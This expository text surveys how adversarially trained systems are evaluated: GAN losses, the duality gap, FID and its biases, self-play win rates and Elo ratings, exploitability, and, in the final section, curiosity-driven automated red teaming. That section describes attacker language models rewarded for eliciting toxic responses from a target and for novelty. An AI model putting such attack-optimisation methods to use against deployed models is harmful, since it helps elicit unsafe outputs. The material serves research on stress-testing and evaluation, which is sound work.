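Arjovsky and colleagues proposed training on the Wasserstein distance instead. This distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They illustrated the difference with two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. The Wasserstein distance between the segments is θ, so it shrinks steadily as they approach each other, while the JSD stays at log 2 until they coincide, when it drops to 0.

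Nobody can compute the Wasserstein distance directly for images, but a theorem gives another route to it:

K·W = max over f of ( E_data[f(x)] − E_z[f(G(z))] )

Here W is the distance and f ranges over all functions whose slope never exceeds K. A network called the critic takes the place of f and can output any number, not just a probability. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update and kept its slope bounded by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01.

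"Wasserstein GAN" reports that the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance tracked image quality in three set-ups. The estimate fell steadily with a simple generator and quickly with a convolutional one, and the images improved in both cases. In the third set-up, the learning rates were so high that training failed, and neither the estimate nor the images changed. The evidence consists of smoothed curves shown beside sample images, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

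The claim is plausible within a single run, because the extra updates keep the critic closer to its optimum and less of the change in the loss should come from the critic lagging behind. But Arjovsky and colleagues did not offer the loss as a way to evaluate finished models. The factor K depends on the critic's architecture, so losses from different critics have different scales. If one critic allows slopes ten times as steep as another, the same generator can have a loss of 0.5 with one and 5 with the other. They added that a critic's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close the estimate is to the true distance.

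*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) argues that the loss in good Wasserstein GANs is usually a poor approximation of the Wasserstein distance, and that this helps them because the true distance compares images pixel by pixel, which matches human perception poorly. If so, a falling critic loss may still accompany better images, but the theorem does not explain why, and researchers would have to check the correlation again for each new kind of model.

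### The duality gap

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, replaced the current opponent with the worst one they could find. They write M for half of V, so the ambiguous value becomes −log 2 ≈ −0.693. For a generator G and a discriminator D, the duality gap is

DG(G, D) = max over D′ of M(G, D′) − min over G′ of M(G′, D)

The first term of the duality gap measures the generator against the best possible discriminator, and the second measures the discriminator against the best possible generator. The gap is never negative, and it is zero when neither network could do better by changing alone. If the networks have unlimited capacity, the gap is also at least as large as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated data distributions.

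In the invented example, the cats-only generator with the untrained discriminator had the same V as a perfect pair. Its duality gap is −0.477 − (−0.693) = 0.216, which equals the JSD between the generator's images and the real ones, while the perfect pair's gap is 0. Grnarova and colleagues call the first term of the gap the minimax loss. It is −0.477 for both the cats-only and the dogs-only generator, and it does not depend on which discriminator was in use when training stopped.

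Estimating the gap at a checkpoint takes three steps:

1. Divide the data into three separate parts, and train the GAN on the first.
2. Freeze both networks. Use the second part to train a copy of the discriminator against the frozen generator, and a copy of the generator against the frozen discriminator, for a set number of updates.
3. Compute the two terms on the third part and subtract.

The researchers tested this on artificial data with known clusters. A stable GAN that covered all 25 clusters of a grid had a gap of 0.03, and an unstable one that covered only 3 had a gap of 12.09. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits ended up generating only one digit, the gap was flat but above zero, so the failure could be detected from the gap's value but not from the shape of its curve.

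In a comparison of four GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, computing the gap took 27 seconds per model, with 150 updates for each opponent. The minimax loss took 7 seconds, and the Fréchet Inception Distance, described below, took 120. All three measures ranked the four models in the same order.

The larger problem is that the duality gap can only be estimated in practice. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known, so researchers use opponents that are good but not optimal. If each opponent falls short of the optimum by up to ε, the estimated gap can be smaller than the JSD by up to 2ε. A weak opponent can therefore make a bad generator look good, just as a weak discriminator does in the training log.

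The estimated gap also depends on the number of updates. Grnarova and colleagues estimated a gap of 10.02 for one collapsed GAN after 500 updates and 12.3 after 2,000. Their five test models kept the same order throughout, so they recommend using the same number of updates for every model compared.

The gap also scores both networks together, although most users want only the generator. For one GAN without regularisation (constraints that stabilise the discriminator), the gap correlated at only 0.32 with the Fréchet Inception Distance, compared with 0.88 for the minimax loss. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. The minimax loss is therefore the better choice for evaluating a finished generator.

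### A frozen network in place of the discriminator

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced a measure that does without any opponent. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) relies on Inception-v3, an image classifier that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier stays frozen and turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The evaluator computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for real images (r) and generated images (g), and then

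FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances, and lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If a collapsed generator matches the real mean but has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, the FID is 4.

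Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, swirls or black rectangles to photographs of faces. The older Inception Score, which does not use the real images, sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way.

"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." computed FID during training, every 1,000 updates for one type of GAN, using 50,000 generated images each time. These training scores used a fixed reference, and they revealed failures in the runs. On the face data, the usual training method improved faster at first, but every run later diverged. Its best FID was 21.4, compared with 12.5 when the two networks had separate learning rates.

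### A large comparison under one measure

A common measure let researchers check whether the many GAN variants were really improvements. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, along with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that trains without an opponent. They gave all the models similar architectures and tried 100 combinations of training settings for each model on each of four datasets. They then retrained each model with its best settings 50 times from different random starting points. Repeating the work would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

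The table gives the mean FID over the repeated runs for six of the eight models. The last row compares real training images with real test images, as a guide to the lowest score a generator is likely to reach.

| Model | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
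| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |
| Real images | 1.25 | 2.60 | 5.19 | 2.27 |

The non-saturating GAN, which Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014, trains the generator to raise log D(G(z)) because the original objective gives it too weak a signal early in training. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any newer variant consistently beat it. Their table gives some reason to doubt that conclusion, since the Wasserstein GAN had a lower mean on all four datasets, although the difference on MNIST was only 0.1.

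"Are GANs Created Equal? A Large-Scale Study" found that most models reached similar scores when given enough settings to try, and that a worse method with a large search budget could beat a better one with a small budget. It therefore recommends reporting the distribution of the best Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for a stated budget, because a single best score may reflect how long the developers searched.

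Lucic and colleagues computed FID against test images every five passes through the data and kept the lowest (best) score from each run. They therefore used the test images to choose the checkpoint, and a run that later collapsed still received its best earlier score.

### Bias from the number of images

FID scores computed from different numbers of images are not comparable, even if the network is frozen. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) reports that the FID of one unchanging face generator was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each.

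Small samples give noisy estimates of the means and covariances, and the noise raises the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) on average. Even with 10,000 images, *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports an FID of about 8.1 between the training and test images of CIFAR-10, and both sets are real photographs from the same source.

Using the same number of images for every model would solve the problem if the bias were the same for every model. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that it is not. For N generated images, the expected score is approximately

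FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N

where K, unrelated to the K of the Wasserstein critic, differs between generators. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 5 and a K of 20,000, and generator B a true FID of 6 and a K of 5,000. With 10,000 images A scores 7.0 and B scores 6.5, so B appears better. With 50,000 images A scores 5.4 and B scores 6.1. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two GANs with identical architectures that they had trained separately. Since every checkpoint is a different generator, the same could happen between two checkpoints of one run.

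One way to correct the bias that a finite sample introduces into the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is to compute FID for several sample sizes N, fit a straight line against 1/N and read off the value at 1/N = 0. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed an alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same features without this bias.

Chong and Forsyth conclude that no comparison at a fixed sample size is reliable, while Lucic and colleagues consider comparisons reliable when samples are large. These positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because the bias shrinks as the sample grows. At 50,000 images, the bias cannot explain a 20-point gap between two models, but it might explain a half-point gap.

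Software differences also affect scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the same generator scored 5.30 with the TensorFlow copy of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a similar problem with the code that resizes images before they enter the network. A frozen reference has to include all of this code as well as the network's parameters.

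### Gains that come from the frozen network's features

FID can also fall without any visible improvement in the images. Inception-v3 learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, which include seat belts and bow ties but not people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the parts of generated portraits with the most influence on FID mostly lay outside the face.

They then lowered the score without changing the generator. From 250,000 generated portraits they drew 50,000, favouring images that brought the Inception features closer to those of the real photographs. FID fell 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78. With features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the distance fell by only 4%. The selected portraits did not look clearly better than the rest. KID fell by 88%, so removing the bias from sample size does not fix this problem.

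Developers can produce the same distortion by accident. Projected FastGAN, for example, has a discriminator built on a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2, another GAN, at a point where their FIDs were similar. Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted, and StyleGAN2 also scored better on the CLIP-based distance. They believe that ImageNet features leaked through the discriminator into the generator, which would make this a mild case of over-optimising against a fixed evaluator.

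Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run, but they see a risk in using it to compare very different architectures or training methods. For models that use ImageNet networks, they advise confirming any improvement with a network that was not trained on ImageNet. Lucic and colleagues point out that FID also cannot detect copying, since a generator that only reproduced its training images would score almost perfectly.

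### How researchers score image generators in 2026

FID remains in regular use, but recent papers supplement it with scores from other frozen networks. *AdvFD* (2026) uses an adversarial version of the Fréchet distance as a training loss for image generators. Training on the distance worsens the problem with Inception features, because the loss can directly reward matching the networks used for the final score. The paper therefore reports three measures, each from 50,000 images: ordinary FID, an average over six networks, and an average intended to show whether the gains carry over to networks not used in training. The last is the closest to a held-out test, though it may still miss a fault that all the networks share.

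*Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) studies generators that produce an image in one step, and it separates training-time scores from final ones. During training, an evaluator computes distances in six feature spaces every 1,250 updates. The final FID comes from the official script, and the paper states that the evaluator's Inception distance is not the official FID. When averaging distances, the paper divides each by a reference value because raw distances from different networks have different scales.

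Researchers working with images other than ordinary photographs have to decide whether Inception features are meaningful for them. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses images that record many more wavelengths than red, green and blue. Its main score is a Fréchet distance computed on features from a network trained on such images, and an Inception-based version serves as a secondary check.

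*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) compares GANs with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, at adding signs of disease to healthy scans. It keeps Inception for computing FID and adds two baselines from real scans. The first is the FID between two batches of scans of the same class, which shows how large the score can be from sampling differences alone. The second is the FID between healthy scans and scans with disease, the difference that a successful generator should reproduce.

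## Win rates and ratings in self-play games

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself. TD-Gammon reached expert level at backgammon this way, and AlphaGo, which combined self-play with examples from human games, beat the world champion at Go. The method needs no outside opponent of suitable strength, because the opponent improves as the player does. For the same reason, the win rate during training is a poor measure of the program's strength.

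*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play methods by two rules. The first determines which old versions of the learner to keep, and the second determines which of them the learner plays next. In the simplest method, the learner always plays its newest version. The program that reached superhuman level at the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games that way and 20% against earlier versions.

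### Why a player scores 50% against its own copy

A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same options and the result depends only on the strategies, not on which player uses which. In such a game, a player scores 50% on average against an exact copy of itself, however skilled it is, if a draw counts as half a win. This is because the two players have the same expected score, and their scores add up to 100%. In chess and Go one side moves first, but the average is still 50% if each player takes each side equally often.

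A program that always plays against its newest version has a 50% win rate throughout training. In the equation that splits a change in score into a model part and a reference part, the two parts cancel exactly.

Adding old versions as opponents moves a player's win rate away from 50%, but the new figure depends on how often it plays them. Suppose a player wins 50% of its games against its current version and 90% against older ones. If older versions make up 20% of its games, its overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. If the developers raise that share to half, the win rate rises to 70%, although the player is no better than before.

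### How chained Elo ratings can rise without progress

Many developers report ratings instead of win rates. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player i a rating r_i and predicts

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. Only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction. Turning the formula round gives the difference that matches a win rate p:

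r_i − r_j = 400 · log10(p/(1 − p))

For a win rate of 90%, the difference is 400 · log10(9), or about 382 points.

Now suppose a team rates each new version only from its matches against the version before, and adds up the differences. Suppose also that the program has three styles of play, which beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, each winning 90% of the time against the style it beats. Training finds the style that beats the current one, then the style that beats that, and so on:

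| Version | Style | Chained rating | True win rate against version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rock | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | paper | 382 | 90% |
| 2 | scissors | 763 | 10% |
| 3 | rock | 1,145 | 50% |

After three steps the program has gained 1,145 points and is back at the strategy it started with. Its rating implies that version 3 would beat version 0 in 729 games out of 730, but the two versions are identical. Thirty steps would add about 11,450 points. A program that really became 382 points stronger at every step would produce the same record, so matches between neighbouring versions can't distinguish the two programs.

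Playing every version against every other stops the ratings from climbing, but they then carry very little information. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every pairing, although each pairing has a clear favourite.

An agent's rating also depends on which other agents are in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that the ratings of unchanged agents could shift significantly when the set of evaluated agents changed. It therefore gives Elo scores only as supplementary information, alongside win rates.

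### The Red Queen effect

Researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s in work on co-evolution, in which two populations of programs compete and the best performers in each are copied with small changes. Each program's score depends on its current opponents, which are evolving too. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared such contests in nature to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. Predators may get faster over thousands of generations but catch no more prey, because the prey get faster too.

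Cliff and Miller (1995), who were evolving programs for pursuit and evasion, proposed a way round this. After the run, they played the best individual from each generation against the best opponent from that generation and every earlier one, and displayed the results as a grid of shaded squares. If a population has improved steadily, its later members beat old opponents by growing margins, and the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If it has cycled through the same strategies, a player beats recent opponents but loses to some older ones, which should produce diagonal bands.

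Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, agreed that a graph of scores against current opponents is "effectively meaningless", but they found the grids harder to read than their inventors had hoped. Of 22 published examples, eight showed smooth progress, four were almost uniform and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had the regular bands, though some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling.

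To check this, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 players to play rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. In their simplest set-up, the populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the grid did show bands. Other experiments showed that irregular cycling produces a tartan pattern, and that random drift, in which strategies wander without responding to the opponent, can produce one too. A tartan grid is therefore good evidence against steady progress, but it is not enough to tell what happened instead. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend also looking at the strategies, for example by recording when each population starts to favour a particular move.

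An agent that beats every past opponent may still lose to new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against ancient ones, and global progress, against new ones. They report that competitive co-evolution experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and that in most of them the competitors ended up abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. AlphaGo's victory over a human champion shows that training that includes self-play can produce global progress, but this evidence came from an opponent outside the training run. Hernandez and colleagues still found cycles when they compared several self-play methods in a simple environment.

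*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured global progress directly. It used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model evolved a new program to defeat all its predecessors. The set of opponents changed every round, but by less each time, because each new program made up a smaller share of it.

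The researchers then tested the programs against held-out human-written ones. Programs from a single round, each evolved against one opponent, collectively defeated or matched 283 of 294 human programs, but any one of them defeated only about 28%. The first figure is based on the best result that any program achieved against each opponent, so it greatly overstates how well a single program would do. With more rounds, individual programs did better against the human-written ones, which is evidence of global progress that scores from inside the run could not have provided.

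### Cross-play matrices and cycles

Cliff and Miller's grid covers half of a cross-play matrix, because it leaves out matches against opponents from later generations. The full matrix, like the earlier matrix for attackers and defenders, also shows whether an early version can beat a later one.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) built a matrix of win rates for agents that learned simulated badminton by self-play. The opponents were 30 frozen checkpoints, saved every 200,000 steps up to 6 million, and each cell gives a win rate over 200 rallies. Near 50%, a cell has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Averaging over all 30 opponents, for a total of 6,000 rallies, reduces the margin to little more than one point. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but some did badly against particular older styles.

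Ding also used frozen opponents to compare two ways of choosing opponents in training, with five independent runs of each. Agents that trained mostly against recent checkpoints stopped improving at around 3 million steps. Those that switched at that point to a wider range of old checkpoints kept improving until 5 or 6 million. In another test, Ding made the agents return towards the centre of the court after a shot instead of moving where they had learned to. Their average rating fell by roughly 250 points, from about 1,683 to 1,429.

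Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split a cross-play matrix into a transitive part, which a single rating per player can describe, and a cyclic part, which it cannot. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each win rate p_ij into a lead A_ij = log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)), which is positive if i usually beats j.
2. Average each player's leads over all n players, itself included. This average is the player's rating, r_i.
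3. Subtract r_i − r_j from each lead. What remains is the cyclic part.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, every player has one positive lead and one negative lead of the same size, so all the ratings are zero and the whole matrix is cyclic.

Ratings describe the matrix perfectly only if the leads cancel around every group of three:

A_ij + A_jk + A_ki = 0

The Elo leads around the rock-paper-scissors cycle add up to 1,145 points, the same amount the chained ratings gained in one trip around it. The test therefore detects the error that can't be seen in the chained ratings alone.

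Real programs form such cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for two versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. The version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of their games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating with two more numbers per player gave the right favourite in all three, though a formula with more adjustable numbers will generally fit the same results more closely.

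The test can fail even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The players have a clear order, but the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to about 70 Elo points instead of zero, because under Elo, A should beat C more often than it beats B. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games tend to be of this kind, with a consistent order but strengths that do not add up. It proposes a different split, in which the transitive part does not have to be an Elo rating. To find out whether players beat one another in a circle, a reader can check who wins each pairing.

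Ananda Kumar (2026) did this in *Alpha-Kitten* for Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Among the 20 best agents from several self-play runs, 15% of all possible trios formed a cycle, in which each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other. If a coin toss decided the stronger agent in each pair, the share would be 25%, so the agents had some common order of strength, but it was far from complete. In a tournament of 50 agents, the one that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. An agent can win many games by beating weak opponents by wide margins while narrowly losing to several strong ones, so which agent is best depends on whether the evaluator counts games won or opponents beaten.

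### Exploitability

A best response to a player is the strategy that does best against that player. A player's exploitability is how badly it loses to a best response, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this by the best response's win rate.

A rock-paper-scissors player that chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% does worst against an opponent that always plays paper. That opponent wins 50% of the games, draws 30% and loses 20%. Counting a draw as half a win, it scores 65%, which is the player's exploitability. A player that chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 50%. This is the lowest possible in a symmetric game, since an opponent can always score 50% by copying the player's strategy. Both players score 50% in self-play, so their self-play scores don't show that the first is more exploitable.

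Unlike an Elo rating, exploitability does not depend on which opponents are in the pool. It does require finding the best response to a player, which is difficult. In large games, researchers have to train an opponent, called an exploiter, against the frozen player. A weak exploiter makes a fragile player look safe, so the estimate is only a lower bound, as with the duality gap for GANs. *Reinforcement Learning* recommends using the same training algorithm and settings for the exploiter of every model compared. This makes the comparison fairer, but that algorithm may still find one model's faults harder to detect than another's.

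A player with low exploitability does not necessarily win often. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses each move at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but it scores only 50% against an opponent that always plays rock, when playing paper would score 100%. Someone who expects ordinary opponents needs to know the average win rate against them as well as the worst case.

### Fixed opponents in StarCraft and chess

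Most developers settle for a fixed list of opponents. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) sets up such a list for agents that learn the strategy game StarCraft II from recordings of human games. The seven opponents are the game's own "very hard" bot and six trained reference agents. During training, the researchers test an agent only against the bot, which takes much less computation, and use the results to adjust settings and drop weak candidates. They test finished agents against all seven opponents.

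Mathieu and colleagues summarize the results with two measures. The first is an Elo rating, for which they give the bot 1,000 points and keep the ratings of all seven opponents fixed while they rate the new agent. The second is robustness, which they define as one minus the lowest win rate against any of the seven. The reported values only make sense as the lowest win rate itself, since the strongest agent scores 100%. They also describe robustness as one minus exploitability, so that higher is better, which fits the lowest win rate too.

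| Agent | Robustness (lowest win rate) | Elo | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 50% | 1,578 | 95% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 43% | 1,548 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned behaviour cloning | 36% | 1,485 | 95% |
| Behaviour cloning | 25% | 1,380 | 88% |
| AlphaStar Supervised (all races) | 8% | 1,171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar Final | 100% | 2,968 | 100% |

Behaviour cloning means imitating the recorded players. AlphaStar Final also learned by playing the game and used several orders of magnitude more computing power.

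Win rates against the bot alone would rank the top agents poorly. Offline Actor-Critic has the highest win rate against it among the first five agents but a lower Elo rating than MuZero Supervised with search. MuZero Supervised with search and the fine-tuned imitator both beat the bot 95% of the time, yet their ratings differ by 93 points. The 50% robustness of MuZero Supervised is the maximum for any of the seven opponents, because each also plays a copy of itself. AlphaStar Final is not on the list of opponents, so it can score 100%. An agent that won every game would have an infinite Elo rating, and Mathieu and colleagues say that researchers would then have to add stronger opponents.

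Training loss was an even less reliable measure than results against the bot. The imitating agent reached a lower loss with an LSTM, a form of memory, than without one, but it beat the bot only 70% of the time with the LSTM, compared with 84% without it.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, ran into the same problem in a more expensive training run, which took two and a half days on eight graphics processors to train a chess program from scratch by self-play. The program learned from a replay buffer of positions that grew and turned over throughout the run, and training loss measured how well the network fitted that buffer.

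During development, an automatic rule replaced the current network with a larger one once the larger one's loss was low enough. The larger network's loss was lower partly because it had received extra training on the same positions. It was about 270 Elo points weaker than the network it replaced, which means an expected score of roughly 17% against it. Braun changed the rule so that a new network must score at least 48% in each of two consecutive matches against the old one. Testing on a frozen set of positions would not have solved the problem, because in an earlier run the program kept getting stronger after its accuracy on a fixed dataset had largely stopped improving.

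Braun therefore measured strength in matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, and fixed the number of positions Stockfish could examine per move. A time limit would have made the opponent stronger on a faster computer. Each match used 50 openings, played once with each colour, and the games never became training data. The program's rating is the opponent's published rating plus the Elo difference that corresponds to the match score.

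The program scored 53% at its deepest search against an opponent rated 3,230, which gives it a rating of 3,251 (95% interval 3,206 to 3,297). The same network was rated 1,658 without search, so a rating means little without the search budget.

Braun played two Stockfish levels at each search budget, which gives some idea of how much the choice of opponent matters. The two resulting ratings differed by 4 points at the deepest search, but at 100 searches per move they were 2,328 and 2,456. The intervals account only for chance in the game results, not for errors in Stockfish's published ratings. Braun also chose the final checkpoint partly by its results against Stockfish during training, so Stockfish was not a fully held-out opponent.

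### What fixed opponents can miss

Testing models against a fixed list of opponents makes their results comparable, but the results still depend on which opponents are chosen. Hernandez and colleagues note that researchers who do this assume the chosen opponents are better than most possible strategies, and rarely justify that assumption. An agent that also trains against a short list may learn those opponents' habits and remain easy for others to beat.

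In the Exploding Kittens experiments, one recipe included fixed outside opponents in training. Its agents were the hardest to beat for all four kinds of outsider (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models). But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, they finished 17.7th on average. A team's decision to pick or reject this recipe would have depended on whether it tested only against outsiders or only among its own agents.

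Neither test searches for an agent's weaknesses, and even very strong Go programs have lost to opponents trained to find such weaknesses. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that opponents trained this way won more than 97% of their games against KataGo. In a 2024 follow-up, strengthened versions of KataGo still lost to newly trained opponents.

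## Curiosity-driven red teaming: novelty scored against a growing history

Developers use automated red teaming to find the weaknesses of language models. An attacker, usually a language model itself, writes prompts, a frozen target model responds, and a judge scores each response. In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained attackers with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when a classifier rated the target's response as unwanted. Such attackers tend to find a few prompts that work and then repeat them, so developers learn little about the other ways their model can fail.

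Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by also rewarding the attacker for novelty. Like the count bonuses for Atari games, their bonus depends on everything the attacker has already produced.

### The reward

The attacker writes a prompt x, the target gives a response y, and the attacker receives

reward = R(y) − β·log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ·log π(x) + B_words(x) + B_meaning(x)

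Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker assigns to its own prompt, and π₀(x) is the probability under the model it started from. The terms work as follows:

- R(y) is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the response is toxic.
- The β term keeps the attacker close to its starting model, so that it goes on writing natural language.
- The λ term, an entropy bonus, encourages randomness by paying more for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write.
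- B_words is minus the prompt's SelfBLEU score, which measures how many of its short word sequences also occur in earlier prompts.
- B_meaning is minus the prompt's similarity in meaning to earlier prompts. A separate network turns each prompt into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 to −1 (opposite directions).

Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001, λ to 0.01 and the weight of each novelty term to 1. When the target was a model that follows instructions, they added a penalty for gibberish.

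Both novelty terms compare the new prompt with every prompt the attacker has generated so far in the run. The target, the classifier and the starting model stay frozen, so this history is the only moving reference in the reward. As with count bonuses, the same prompt tends to get a lower reward later in training, so the total reward may fall while the attacker's success rate rises.

The history seems to help the attacker explore. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus, which doesn't use past prompts, slightly improved variety in meaning but not in wording. The novelty terms improved variety more, and combining them with the entropy bonus worked best.

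### What the evaluation measured

Hong and colleagues reported quality and diversity rather than the novelty reward. Quality is the share of test cases (prompts) whose response the classifier rated as toxic, at thresholds from 0 to 1. It covers every test case from training, about 100,000 when the target had to continue a text and 40,000 when it had to follow instructions. Quality is therefore an attack success rate (ASR) pooled over all attempts.

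Hong and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters as the attacker and ran each method three times. On text continuation, the curiosity method had about the same quality as ordinary reinforcement learning. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it had higher quality at every threshold.

These figures are comparable between methods because the target and classifier are frozen, but like any pooled score, they do not describe the finished attacker. Two attackers with the same quality score could end training in very different states. One might have settled on a prompt that nearly always works, while the other might have just left a successful topic to search for a new one.

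A pooled score also depends on how long training lasts. Suppose an attacker's success rate climbs steadily from 0 to 90% over 300 epochs (rounds of training) and then stays there. Its pooled score is 45% if training stops at that point and 76.5% if it continues to 1,000 epochs, although the finished attacker is equally good in both cases. Hong and colleagues chose the number of epochs for all methods based on when the fastest one had kept its average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row.

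To measure diversity, they kept only the successful test cases, drew 100 random subsets of 100, and averaged the subsets' scores for variety in wording and in meaning. Equal-sized subsets allow a fair comparison between methods with different numbers of successes. But the subsets also come from the whole run. If an attacker wrote one successful prompt 100 times in each epoch and switched to a new one in the next, a random subset of 100 drawn after 1,000 epochs would contain about 95 different prompts. The run would look very diverse, even though the finished attacker would produce only one prompt.

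Small subsets are also a poor measure of coverage, the share of all possible failures that the attacker has found, which the method is meant to increase. If an attacker had found 50,000 different prompts, each subset would contain nearly 100 different ones, hardly more than the 95 for an attacker that had found 1,000.

The evaluation also used no held-out judge or diversity measures. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the quality score, and the novelty terms rewarded the same two kinds of variety that the evaluation measured.

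### How a long history weakens the reward

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that the meaning term stops working as the history grows. They treat it as an average over all past prompts. Suppose there are t past prompts and their mean similarity to a new prompt is s, so the prompt earns −s. If the attacker then writes k copies of it, the mean similarity becomes

(t·s + k)/(t + k)

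A single copy raises the mean by (1 − s)/(t + 1). Since s is at least −1, the rise is at most 2/(t + 1), or 0.0002 after 10,000 prompts. The attacker can therefore repeat an unusual prompt many times and still receive nearly the full reward for it.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues compare each new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours, the past prompts most similar to it. Once the history contains 16 copies of a prompt, the next copy has a similarity of 1 to all its neighbours. The table shows the average similarity over the full history and over the neighbours for an unusual prompt with a mean similarity of −0.1 to 10,000 past prompts, assuming that its similarity to its 16 nearest neighbours starts at 0.3.

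| Copies in the history | Mean similarity to all prompts | Mean similarity to the 16 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0.3 |
| 16 | −0.098 | 1 |
| 100 | −0.089 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

After 100 copies, the original reward drops only from 0.1 to 0.089, a trivial change next to a toxicity score of up to 1. When the reward is computed from nearest neighbours, it reaches its minimum of −1 by the sixteenth copy.

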